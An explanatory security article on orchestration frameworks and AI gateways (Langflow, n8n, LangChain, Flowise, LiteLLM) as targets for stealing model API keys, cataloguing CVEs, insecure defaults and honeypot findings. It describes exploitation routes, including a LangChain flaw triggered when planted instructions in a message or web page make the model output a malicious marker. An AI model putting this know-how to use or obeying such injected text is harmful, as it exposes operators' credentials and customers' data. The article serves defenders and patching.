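# AI orchestration frameworks and leaked model keys as an attack surface

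## What these frameworks do and why they hold so many keys

An orchestration framework is software for building agents and workflows that call AI models and other services. An AI gateway is a server that receives model requests from many applications and forwards them to providers, the companies that sell access to AI models. Both have to store secrets to work. The most tempting to attackers is the model API key, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use a provider's models on the owner's account. These keys alone give outsiders a reason to attack the servers that run this software. Some break in through flaws in the code, while others find a key that somebody left in a public place.

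A provider may sell access directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or through a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock. A framework's maintainer is the company or group that writes and releases it, and the operator is whoever runs a copy on a server. When someone discovers a flaw, the maintainer writes the fix, but each operator has to install it. The provider may notice nothing until strange requests arrive on a customer's account.

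Frameworks come in several forms. LangChain is a library for programmers, while Langflow and n8n let people build a workflow by joining boxes on a screen. AI Singapore's *Building AI-Powered Low-Code Workflows with n8n* (2025) says n8n can connect over 1,000 services, including Google Workspace, Slack and WhatsApp. LiteLLM, from BerriAI, is the best-known open-source gateway. It gives applications one interface to more than 100 providers, according to Real Python's *LiteLLM*.

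Much of this software is widely used. As of 10 October 2026, LiteLLM reported 92.2 million downloads of its Python package in the previous month, 513 million downloads to date of its ready-made server image, and 60,700 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Downloads far outnumber operators because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that 90% of cloud environments run some self-hosted AI software, a category much broader than frameworks and gateways.

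Not all of these products are open source in the strict sense. LiteLLM's core uses the permissive MIT licence, while n8n uses a "fair-code" licence. Under the terms described in n8n's *Community license*, anyone may read and modify the code, but businesses may use it only for their own internal purposes and may not sell it on without a separate agreement. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept limits on use, so n8n does not call itself open source. The difference matters little for security, because operators can run either product on their own servers and attackers can read the source of both.

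### One request, from the customer to the model and back

*Build an AI Customer Support Agent with n8n and GuruSup*, a tutorial on n8n's community forum, shows how to set up a workflow that answers customer messages, such as a question about a double charge. Each message arrives at a webhook, a web address that receives data for the workflow. n8n passes the message to an AI agent, which sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model, and a service called GuruSup delivers the answer by WhatsApp, email or web chat. According to the tutorial, setup takes ten minutes and requires no code. One of the few things the reader needs beforehand is an OpenAI API key, which they enter into n8n.

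In this simple version the framework holds the key and calls the provider itself. A larger company may put a gateway in between. LiteLLM's *What Is an AI Gateway?* follows a billing question through such an arrangement, and with n8n as the calling application it would go roughly like this:

1. n8n sends the customer's question to the gateway along with a virtual key, which is a credential that the gateway issues and that works only there.
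2. The gateway checks the virtual key, what its holder may do, and whether the team behind it has any budget left.
3. It masks personal data such as phone numbers and scans the text for attempts to manipulate the model.
4. It picks a model, attaches the real model API key for that provider, and forwards the request. If the provider is down or overloaded, it tries another one.
5. The provider checks the key, runs the model and adds the cost to the key owner's account.
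6. If the agent has to look up the invoice, the gateway relays that call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI agents connect to outside tools and data.
7. The gateway passes the answer back to n8n as it arrives, and logs the cost and the amount of text.

The customer sees only a reply. Behind it, at least two servers have handled credentials that belong to other companies' systems.

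### Where the secrets sit

n8n encrypts credentials before it saves them to its database. The weak point is the key that unlocks them. By default, as n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* describes, the software generates this key at first launch and saves it in a folder on the same server. n8n advises operators to keep a backup copy elsewhere, but that protects them against losing the key and does nothing against a thief who is already on the machine. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, calls the encryption key n8n's "root of trust": an intruder who can read both it and the database can read every stored credential.

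Langflow also keeps credentials encrypted in its own database. According to Langflow's *Global variables*, it checks the server's environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) and by default copies in any model keys it recognises, so those keys are then stored in two places. EnterpriseDB, a database company that offers Langflow as part of its own platform, warns customers that a single encryption key covers all users' credentials in its flow builder, so a breach of the database or of that key exposes everyone's. It recommends using only credentials for non-sensitive systems in the flow builder and adding production credentials later, when each finished workflow gets its own isolated store.

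A LiteLLM gateway keeps provider keys encrypted in a PostgreSQL database. The gateway's settings contain the database password, as part of the connection address, and the master key or a pointer to it. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes the master key as the administrator's key, which can create all others. If the operator has not set a separate encryption secret, LiteLLM also derives the encryption key from the master key, so the same string can be used to administer the gateway and decrypt the provider keys in its database. The logs, which can include customers' questions and the model's answers, are in plain text unless the operator turns them off.

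With cloud permissions, there may be no key string to find. The operator authorizes a particular server on the cloud platform to, for example, read certain files or call models on Bedrock, and any program on that server can then use those permissions.

Encryption helps if a thief copies only the database, but much less against remote code execution, which is an attacker's ability to run their own program on a server over the network. A gateway has to decrypt its keys to use them, so a program running with the gateway's rights can generally get them too. On decoy servers that Wiz set up, intruders took LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory instead of searching the disk for it. An operator therefore has to treat remote code execution in a framework as credential theft until they have replaced every key the attacker could have reached.

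### How a model API key differs from a password

A person who logs in to a provider's website types a password and often confirms the login on a second device. Many services then let that person generate keys that programs can use without logging in, according to Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The support workflow needs such a key because it has to answer customers overnight, when nobody is awake to approve a login. The key alone is enough to gain access, so a thief can use it from anywhere unless the owner has restricted where it may be used.

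Providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and newer models cost more per token. According to Unit 42, many providers don't limit how many tokens an account may consume, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work. They bill for usage at intervals, so a thief may run up a large sum before the owner sees an invoice. A spending cap would contain the loss by stopping usage at a set amount, while a spend alert only sends a warning that somebody has to read and act on.

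LLMjacking is security firms' term for using AI models through stolen access at the owner's expense. Unit 42 calls it AI token jacking, where "token" means the stolen key, not a chunk of text. Many thieves supply reseller proxies rather than use the models themselves. These services sell model access by routing buyers' requests through pooled accounts or keys, some of them stolen.

To disable a leaked key, operators also have to revoke it at the provider. Langflow holds only a copy of the key or a reference to it, and Langflow's *API keys and authentication* says that removing it from Langflow leaves the key valid at the provider.

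### Why gateways gather keys in one place

An organisation without a gateway tends to have provider keys scattered across dozens of applications. When one leaks, or when a developer leaves, someone has to find every copy and replace it without breaking anything. The gateway exists largely to prevent this, by giving application teams virtual keys so that they never see the real ones. An administrator can cancel a leaked virtual key in seconds without changing the provider accounts. Each virtual key can have its own list of models, budget and expiry date. In LiteLLM's example, a business partner may use one model for up to five dollars a day. The finance department sees all spending in one record, and the security team has one log to watch. *Control LLM Spend and Access with any-llm-gateway*, from Mozilla.ai, describes much the same design in another product, with a master key, virtual keys,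 shared budgets and a log of every request.

Wiz uses the term "credential concentration" for the risk of keeping many keys in one gateway. A single LiteLLM server can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini. It may also have cloud permissions and connections through MCP to internal databases or code. An attacker who takes over the gateway can reach all of these.

Both arguments come from companies with something to sell, but they are compatible. A gateway limits the damage from losing one application's key, but losing the gateway itself is very damaging. Unit 42 recommends a gateway as a defence against key theft (its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells one), and that seems right for a well-guarded server. But if the operator leaves the gateway open to the internet or never changes the default master key, the keys would have been safer stored separately.

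In 2026 an intruder used one such secret to breach LiteLLM's own maintainers. Wang (2026) recounts in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on 27 May a configuration file containing a master key went into a public code repository. The key belonged to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents that is separate from the gateway. Staff soon removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October the intruder used it to enter the platform and took a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. GitHub treats tokens of this type as having already passed the second login check, so it did not ask for another. In the company's other internal systems, the intruder looked mainly for model API keys. Eleven days later, a poisoned release of LiteLLM appeared, a version of the genuine software with malicious code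 added.

### What scores, catalogs and decoys can show

Most public information about attacks on this software comes in a few standard forms, and each supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to.

A CVE is the public identifier for a disclosed software flaw. Software companies, open-source projects and research groups can all assign CVEs once they have joined the programme that runs the list. A CVE establishes that someone reported a flaw and that an authorised body recorded it. CVE counts are a poor guide to which product is safest, because they may reflect how many people were looking for flaws as much as how careless the programmers were. For example, GitGuardian found 48 CVEs for n8n from January 2026 up to the time of its research.

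Many CVEs also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score, the only one NIST has assigned, rates the flaw's built-in characteristics. It leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what a given server has to lose, so a critical flaw on a machine that no outsider can reach may do far less harm than a lesser one on an exposed gateway. Missing information can also raise a score, because NIST assumes the worst and gives 10.0 to a flaw published without details. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has no longer routinely added its own score when the body that submitted the CVE, which can be the maintainer of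 the flawed software, has already supplied one (NIST, 2026).

The KEV catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited, gives more direct evidence of attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a listed flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. An attempted attack counts as exploitation even if it fails or hits a honeypot, a decoy server set up to record attacks, but scanning the internet for vulnerable servers does not. A listing shows that somebody has tried to use the flaw, but it does not show that anybody lost anything. An exploited flaw may also be missing from the catalog because CISA lacks evidence or the maintainer has not produced a fix. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, a listing is one of four factors that decide how fast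 federal agencies must patch. The others are the server's exposure, how far attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

Much of the detail about attackers' methods comes from honeypots. Wiz ran decoys for LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and other AI software and published what they recorded over 90 days. Such records are good evidence of what attackers try and how well they know a particular product, but they can't show how many victims there are, because they cover only attacks on the researcher's own servers, and the researcher chose how exposed to make them. Wiz also sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to check what it logged before accepting its view of how alarming the results are.

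A decoy credential is a fake key that researchers plant in a place such as a public code repository. It triggers an alert when a thief tries it, which can show that someone found the key and how long that took. Researchers need providers' records or victims' accounts to learn what the thief would have done with a working key and how much that would have cost its owner.

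## Flaws in frameworks that run users' code

Someone building the customer-support workflow may need a few lines of code for a step that no ready-made box handles, such as tidying up an invoice number before looking it up. Langflow accepts Python for this, while n8n and Flowise, another visual builder, accept JavaScript. The server runs this code when it runs the workflow. Sending code to the server is a normal use of an orchestration framework, though in most web software it would be a serious defect if an outsider could do it and have the code run.

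These products therefore depend on two safeguards. The server can check who sent the code and reject anyone without an account or without permission to edit workflows. It can also run the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment where code can handle text and numbers but cannot reach the server's files, secrets or operating system. If the login check is missing, a stranger can do whatever a workflow editor can. If code can escape the sandbox, any workflow editor, or anyone who steals an editor's password, can take over the server and the keys stored on it. Langflow's worst flaws have mostly been missing or ineffective access checks, while n8n's have mostly been ways to escape the sandbox.

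### Langflow's code checker

Langflow users can write their own components in an editor that can check the code for mistakes. To check that the modules the code needed were present, the server compiled the submitted code and executed its function definitions. Before version 1.3.0, it did this for anyone who could reach it over the network. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let an attacker remotely run code on the server without logging in and access any data source connected to it. The maintainers fixed the flaw in 1.3.0 by requiring a login.

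The server continued to execute the submitted definitions, but now only for logged-in users. Defining a Python function does not run its body, but Python evaluates some parts of the definition immediately, including the default values for the function's inputs, so code placed there runs during the check. IBM, which owns Langflow through its purchase of the database company DataStax, describes this flaw as CVE-2026-7873 in *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* (2026). Version 1.10.1 removed the execution step, and the server now only compiles the code, which is enough to catch syntax errors.

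IBM gave at least two more CVE numbers to what looks like the same defect. It describes one, CVE-2026-8481, in almost the same terms and with the same remedy. The other, CVE-2026-6543, is the subject of IBM's *Langflow OSS Authenticated Remote Code Execution (RCE) vulnerability* (2026). IBM published that bulletin on 27 April and corrected it on 8 October to say that new restrictions in version 1.9.0 had not fixed the code checker and that operators needed 1.10.1. Operators who followed the earlier guidance could have stopped at a version that was still vulnerable.

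All three flaws formally require an account, but many Langflow servers had auto-login turned on, a setting that signs in every visitor as an administrator without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that the setting was on by default and gave long-lived administrator tokens to anyone who requested them. An attacker without an account could use such a token on the code checker to run code remotely on a Langflow server with default settings, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) describes.

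Version 1.10.1 broke the combination because the checker no longer ran anything. Auto-login was still on by default in version 1.12.8, according to a report by The Hacker News cited in Cornelißen's *Langflow* (2026). Turning it off did not always help, because versions up to 1.10.1 had a built-in administrator name and password, which Langflow applied at startup even if the operator had set others. IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-13446, fixed in version 1.10.2.

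CVE-2026-0768 is also a flaw in the code checker. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found that the checker ran submitted code as root, the most powerful account on a server, and that an attacker could exploit it without logging in. Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws, the Zero Day Initiative, sent the finding to the maintainers on 18 July 2025 and twice asked about progress. It then published *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) on 9 January without a fix, and advised only restricting access to the product.

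SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* gives 1.4.2 as the last affected version, even though Langflow added the login check in 1.3.0. Auto-login is a likely explanation, since a login check stops nobody if the server signs everyone in. If so, the change in 1.10.1 should also have closed this flaw, but Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* found no source that names a fixed version. Holm Security, which sells vulnerability scanning, recommends 1.12.0 or later. That release tightened the checking of custom code and added an optional sandbox, but Holm Security still calls the upgrade "necessary but unverified".

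### Langflow's public workflows

CVE-2026-33017 arose in a feature that is meant to work without a login. It lets an operator publish a workflow for visitors to try, like a demonstration chatbot on a company's website. The server only needs to run the workflow that the operator saved. But according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a visitor could send their own workflow definition, and the server would run it instead, including any Python it contained, without a sandbox. Requiring a login would have defeated the feature's purpose, so the server needed to reject visitors' definitions.

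The fix is in Langflow 1.9.0, though several public sources wrongly named a 1.8 release. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security company JFrog, traced the confusion in March in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database treated that version as safe, while the maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0. The two researchers found no fix in the code of 1.8.2. They then tried a published exploit on that version, and it ran their code on both the Python package and the ready-made server image.

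The maintainers confirmed the finding and had the GitHub entry corrected, and NVD now lists 1.8.2 as vulnerable. But 1.9.0 was not yet out when JFrog published its findings, so operators who wanted to be safe had to remove Langflow or switch to a development version. One group of users had just requested and received a server image of 1.8.2 so that they could upgrade to it.

More flaws followed in the same feature. Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* again describes visitors supplying their own Python to a public workflow, in versions before 1.9.2. This may be a gap in the 1.9.0 fix or a second CVE number for an overlapping defect. By July Langflow had a function that checked public workflows against a list of components that could run code, and blocked any it found. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) records that the list left out several agent components that could also run code. Version 1.10.2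 fixed this.

The check also has to run everywhere a stranger can start a workflow. Langflow can publish an agent for other agents to call through the Agent-to-Agent standard. That route did not call the function that guarded the other public routes, so if an operator had turned the feature on and published an agent without requiring a login, a stranger could run Python on the server. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* lists this flaw as CVE-2026-19286 and gives version 1.11.2 as the fix.

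The same bulletin describes two ways around a setting that operators can use to forbid custom code, so that people can build workflows only from approved components. In the first, one of the approved components lacked a check that applied to similar ones. In the second, an attacker could put code in a field meant for the name of a data type, and Langflow would evaluate it. Both attacks required an account. IBM had also fixed a weakness in how Langflow checked imported modules in version 1.11.0. IBM describes another case where connections to models skipped a check on web addresses that Langflow applied elsewhere. This let logged-in users direct the server's requests to internal systems, including the address where a cloud server may be able to fetch its own credentials.

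In most of these cases, Langflow's developers had written a suitable check but had not applied it to every route, or had listed only some of the things it needed to block. The pattern continued in late October, when IBM announced two more critical flaws that attackers could exploit without an account, affecting every version up to 1.12.8. Cornelißen reports that one was in the listing of tools available through MCP and the other was an incomplete fix to the auto-login check. Version 1.13.0 fixed both. IBM tells operators who run Langflow without a password to switch to a password login before installing it.

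### A file name that leads out of the folder

Users can upload documents to Langflow, such as a product manual for the support agent to consult. The server saved each document under its uploaded filename without checking that name, so an attacker could add a path to another folder and write a file anywhere Langflow had permission to write. Security professionals call this path traversal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Tenable found the flaw, CVE-2026-5027, and tried three times in January and February to contact the maintainers before publishing it in late March.

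Many servers automatically run whatever they find in certain places, such as the folder for scheduled tasks, so an attacker who can write files there can usually get remote code execution. The official score assumes the attacker has an account with few rights. VPN Central's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* points out that auto-login lowers that barrier too. Version 1.9.0 fixes the flaw.

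### Why n8n's expression filter kept failing

In n8n, a user can type an expression into most fields of a workflow, for instance to insert the customer's name from the incoming message into a reply. Expressions are short pieces of JavaScript, and n8n evaluated them within its own running program. It therefore had to allow harmless expressions and block any that tried to access the operating system, so it inspected each one and rewrote risky parts before running it.

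Unsafe JavaScript is very difficult to filter out. Almost every value in the language has links to the objects and functions behind it, and an attacker who follows those links far enough can reach a function that creates and runs new code. There are many ways to write each step, and new versions of the language can add more, so a filter has to block every one of them to keep the attacker out.

In December 2025, n8n disclosed CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in how it evaluated expressions. n8n did not properly isolate expressions from the rest of the program, so an expression could reach the tools the program used to control the server. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 by adding further restrictions.

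Researchers soon found ways past them. In CVE-2026-25049, n8n's developers had assumed that the name of an object's property would always be text, and had declared it as text in the source code. TypeScript, the language they used, checks such declarations only when the program is compiled. An attacker could therefore supply something other than text while the program was running, and the filter failed to recognise it as forbidden. n8n fixed this in versions 1.123.17 and 2.5.2. Next, in CVE-2026-27577, the part of n8n that rewrote expressions had no rule for one form of JavaScript, so a reference to the server's own process passed through unchanged. n8n fixed this in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1.

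All three flaws require an account with permission to create or edit workflows, which limits who can exploit them but does not make them minor. A company may let dozens of employees build workflows without meaning to give any of them control of the server or access to their colleagues' credentials. An insider or intruder who saves a malicious workflow can also attach it to a public webhook, which lets anyone who knows the address trigger it.

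A related flaw, CVE-2026-27493, let people without an account attack some n8n set-ups. It affected servers where the operator had published a web form that showed a visitor's answer on the next page. n8n evaluated that page's text twice, so if the visitor had typed an expression as their answer, n8n ran it the second time. The visitor could combine this with a sandbox escape such as CVE-2026-27577 to take over the server. The versions that fixed CVE-2026-27577 also fixed this flaw.

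### An n8n flaw that began with reading files

CVE-2026-21858, which the security company Cyera found and named Ni8mare, also involved public forms, in this case ones that accept file uploads. No expression filter could have prevented it. When a browser uploads a file, it labels the request as containing files, and the server saves the file and records its location. n8n did not check the label before handling the request. An attacker could therefore send a different type of request that supplied its own file location, and n8n would treat a file already on the server as the visitor's upload.

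If the workflow showed visitors the file's contents, or let them ask a chatbot about the file, an attacker could read the server's files one by one. The most important are n8n's database and its encryption key. With both, the attacker could read the stored credentials and forge an administrator's session, then build a workflow that runs commands. The attacker needed no account, only a suitable form on the public internet.

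n8n fixed this flaw in 1.121.0, which was still vulnerable to the first expression flaw. The two fit together well for an attacker, because the forged session supplied the account that CVE-2025-68613 required. A flaw that needs a login is therefore a poor reason to delay an update if another flaw on the same server can provide one.

### LangChain and LangGraph

LangChain is a library, so it has no login page. The programmer who builds it into an application decides who can use that application, and so whether an attacker needs an account. The recorded flaws are mistakes in handling data, which may come from a source the programmer never considered a threat, such as the model's answer.

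CVE-2025-68664, from December 2025, is the clearest case. Applications often save a conversation and load it again later. LangChain adds a marker to its own objects when it saves them so that it can rebuild them on loading, but it did not check whether ordinary data contained the same marker. If an attacker's text contained the marker, LangChain would treat that text as a genuine object the next time it loaded the conversation. The object could refer to a secret in the server's environment variables, where many applications keep their model API keys, and LangChain would fill in the secret's value by default.

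The attacker could also send the data indirectly, by writing instructions in a message or a web page that caused the model to include the marker in its reply, which the application would then save as usual. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of its core package. These versions mark user data to distinguish it from LangChain's own objects, limit which objects can be loaded, and no longer read secrets from the environment by default.

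LangGraph, a companion library, saves an agent's progress so that it can resume after an interruption, and one storage option is a SQLite database. In CVE-2025-67644, LangGraph copied the names of search filters into a database command without checking them. If an application let users choose those names, an attacker could change the command and read other people's saved conversations. Version 3.0.1 of the SQLite storage package fixes this. LangChain's maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-34070 in March 2026. It resembles Langflow's file-name flaw, but it let attackers only read files, not write them. A function for loading saved prompts followed any file path in the configuration, and version 1.2.22 of the core package restricts this behavior.

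An n8n operator can see which version their server runs, but LangChain is a library and may be inside an application that somebody else built. The application's users have to wait until its developer includes the new version.

### Flowise

Flowise does much the same job as Langflow and has similar kinds of flaws. It lets users connect an agent to outside tools through MCP, and the server has to start a program for some of these tools. This feature worked as its designers intended, but before version 3.0.1 a default installation required no login, so a stranger could use it to run commands of their choice (CVE-2025-8943).

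CVE-2025-59528 affected the same group of features. When a user entered settings for an outside tool, Flowise ran the text as JavaScript, with full access to the server, instead of reading it as plain data. To exploit this, an attacker needed an API key for the Flowise server. Another flaw, CVE-2025-58434, could help them get into an account. The password-reset feature sent the reset code back to whoever requested it instead of only to the account owner's email address, so a stranger who knew an administrator's email address could change the password and log in. Version 3.0.6 fixed both flaws.

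### Are these products unusually insecure?

*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists twelve Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited. Only one was known to have been exploited before 2026. The three work for VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws, and they compiled the list from its catalog and CISA's. Going by the recorded class of each flaw, four involve injecting code, and four are failures to check who sent a request, where it came from or what the sender was allowed to do. Two are path traversal, one exposes sensitive information and one loads functions from an untrusted source.

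The list covers only one product and only the flaws that attackers have used, so it cannot show how Langflow compares with other software. The classes also overlap. VulnCheck's list has CVE-2025-3248 under missing authentication and CVE-2026-9198 under code injection, though both led to the same code checker. At least six CVE numbers describe ways to abuse that one feature, so counting CVEs would suggest six separate mistakes.

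Popularity explains part of the increase. Reiter and colleagues put Langflow at 153,000 stars on GitHub, and researchers from Trend Micro, Tenable, Palo Alto Networks, JFrog and the Norwegian company mnemonic have all examined it. Some of the flaws they found were old. The code checker was already executing function definitions in early 2025, when the maintainers began requiring a login to use it. Most of the reports about the checker came a year later, when its code was no worse but more people were reading it.

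IBM's bulletins are weaker evidence on this point than they appear. Nearly all of them give 1.0.0 as the first affected version, including the one for the Agent-to-Agent flaw. But Langflow 1.0 came out in 2024, before Google announced the Agent-to-Agent standard in April 2025. IBM may enter 1.0.0 by default, in which case the bulletins don't show when a flaw first appeared.

Sandboxes also had escapes long before the current AI products existed. The maintainer of vm2, a widely used JavaScript sandbox, abandoned it for a time in 2023 after researchers kept finding ways out. Jenkins, an older tool that runs developers' build scripts, has had a long series of sandbox escapes too. n8n's trouble with expressions looks similar. Any product that filters a full programming language within its own process is likely to have the same problem, whether or not it calls an AI model.

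Heavy scrutiny does not explain the insecure defaults, however. Langflow signed strangers in as administrators, Flowise shipped without a login, and both products gave those strangers a way to run commands. Security engineers have warned against such defaults for decades, and they are easy to spot. Reiter and colleagues suggest that makers of new AI products can overlook basic security principles when adoption is rapid, and the evidence supports them in these cases. Maintainers also responded poorly at times. A Langflow flaw reported by Trend Micro went unfixed for almost six months, and several later fixes blocked only one of the ways to exploit a problem.

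To show that agent frameworks are less secure than other software, a study would have to compare them with products of similar size and age that also run users' code and that researchers have checked for flaws just as thoroughly. Criticism of the default settings in Langflow and early versions of Flowise doesn't require that comparison, because it is based on how the products behaved as installed, before an operator changed any settings.

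The table gives the main flaws in each product. "Account" means that the attacker needs a login on the affected server.

| Flaw | Class | Login needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow CVE-2025-3248 | Code checker open to strangers | None | 1.3.0 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-0768 | Code checker runs submitted code | None | No confirmed version |
| Langflow CVE-2026-6543, CVE-2026-7873 | Code checker runs submitted code | Account | 1.10.1 |
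| Langflow CVE-2026-9198 | Auto-login combined with code checker | None with default settings | 1.10.1 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | Public workflow runs a visitor's code | None | 1.9.0 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-48519 | Public workflow runs a visitor's code | None | 1.9.2 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-13448 | Incomplete list of blocked components | None | 1.10.2 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-19286 | Missing check on Agent-to-Agent route | None, if the operator has published an open agent | 1.11.2 |
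| Langflow CVE-2026-5027 | Path traversal when writing files | Account, which auto-login supplies | 1.9.0 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-13446 | Built-in administrator password | None | 1.10.2 |
| n8n CVE-2025-68613 | Sandbox escape through expressions | Account | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| n8n CVE-2026-25049 | Sandbox escape through expressions | Account | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
| n8n CVE-2026-27577 | Sandbox escape through expressions | Account | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
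| n8n CVE-2026-27493 | Form evaluates a visitor's answer | None, with a suitable form | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| n8n CVE-2026-21858 | File reading through upload forms | None, with a suitable form | 1.121.0 |
| LangChain CVE-2025-68664 | Unsafe loading of saved data | Depends on the application | Core package 1.2.5, 0.3.81 |
| LangChain CVE-2026-34070 | Path traversal when reading files | Depends on the application | Core package 1.2.22 |
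| LangGraph CVE-2025-67644 | Database command injection | Depends on the application | SQLite storage package 3.0.1 |
| Flowise CVE-2025-8943 | Command feature without a login | None with default settings | 3.0.1 |
| Flowise CVE-2025-59528 | Tool settings run as code | API key for the server | 3.0.6 |
| Flowise CVE-2025-58434 | Password-reset code sent to the requester | None | 3.0.6 |

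## Gateways and workflow servers with weak login checks

Langflow and n8n need strict login checks because their users can run code on the server. An AI gateway needs them even if it doesn't let users run code, because its administrator can use every provider key stored on it.

Login checks on these servers tend to fail in one of four ways, all of which attackers have tried to exploit. Some servers start with no login. Others have one, but the operator never replaced the example master key from the setup guide. A badly written check may let a request through when it runs into an error, which engineers call "failing open". A rule that exempts one public page from the login may also exempt private functions.

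### LiteLLM servers with no key or the example key

Setting a master key in LiteLLM also turns on its login check. If the operator never set one, versions before 1.82.0 treated every visitor as an administrator. Other operators copied the example key from the setup guide. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that on 9 September the guide still used that key, with a comment advising operators to replace it with a long random string before relying on the gateway.

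In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reports that Wiz's researchers found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and tested whether they accepted the example key. The key worked on 294 of them (9.6%). Of those, 191 had no master key and would have accepted anything. The other 103, about 3.4% of the sample, were using the example key.

The two groups need different remedies. Upgrading to version 1.82.0 stops a gateway without a key from giving strangers administrator access. That version came out in the same month as the scan, so this group has probably shrunk since. Upgrading doesn't protect operators who kept the example key. They have to change it, which they can do on any version.

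No newer figure is available. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but it believes most were honeypots or test systems. Some servers in the February scan may have been decoys too, and any that accepted the example key would have inflated the result. The February scan also missed gateways on private networks, so the 9.6% covers only gateways that anyone on the internet could reach at the time. The share among all LiteLLM operators may be quite different.

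Attackers know about the example key. *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, by the AI agent security vendor Zenity Labs, reports that the company's LiteLLM honeypots received about 3,900 requests to the gateway's administrative functions from 73 internet addresses between February and June 2026. Nearly all came with no key or a well-known default. Some senders tried to create new keys or a new administrator account, and others tried to delete models.

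LiteLLM's maintainers do not count this as a vulnerability. According to The Hacker News, their security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key. The operator makes that mistake and can correct it with a single setting, but the maintainers published an example key that works and could make the gateway refuse to start with it. Many other AI products are no stricter. Wiz names Ollama, which runs models on the operator's own hardware, and the databases ChromaDB and Milvus among those that ship without a login.

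### What a stranger can do as administrator

Wiz's researchers wanted to know whether an intruder with the master key could do more than steal provider keys. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM's source for places where the server might run something a user supplied.

One flaw was in the guardrails, the checks a gateway applies to requests and answers, such as masking phone numbers. Administrators can write their own guardrails in Python. LiteLLM restricted what this code could do when an administrator tested a new guardrail, but ran it immediately without those restrictions when an administrator registered one. This flaw, CVE-2026-59821, let an administrator remotely run code as root inside the gateway's container, the isolated package in which the software runs.

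Wiz and the maintainers agree on how the flaw works but not on how serious it is. The maintainers score it 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker must already have an administrator's account. That seems fair if the gateway's master key is secret, but anyone can act as administrator on a gateway that uses the example key, and a single request was then enough to take over the container. Version 1.82.0 fixed the flaw.

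The researchers also reached the cloud account behind the gateway. LiteLLM lets an administrator create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the internal one where a cloud server fetches its own credentials. The newer version of Amazon's credential service requires special headers, but LiteLLM can forward those too. An intruder could then act with the server's permissions.

This technique has no CVE or fix because LiteLLM's maintainers treat administrators as trusted. Wiz accepts that the feature arguably works as intended. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using the technique outside Wiz's tests.

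### Checks that let a request through when they fail

CVE-2026-59822, the other flaw in Wiz's report, affected gateways whose operators had set a proper master key. LiteLLM's separate login check for connections to MCP tools has to accept both LiteLLM keys and tokens from outside services such as GitHub. LiteLLM can't verify the outside tokens itself and is supposed to pass them on to the tool.

The check first tried the credential as a LiteLLM key. If that failed, it treated the credential as an outside token and opened a session anyway. It could not distinguish a real GitHub token from a random character, so it accepted any text. Shriki reports that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of public gateways.

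The intruder's session carried no particular user's rights, but it could still use any MCP tool that the operator had made available to everyone in LiteLLM. LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for tools it lists as low-risk, such as internal knowledge bases and calendars. These may be low-risk when only colleagues can use them, but the setting would also let an intruder search the company's internal documents. If the operator had opened a database or a code repository in the same way, the intruder could query or change that too.

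The flaw did not grant administrator rights, so an attacker could not use it to reach the guardrail flaw. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) lists version 1.84.0, released in April, as the fix.

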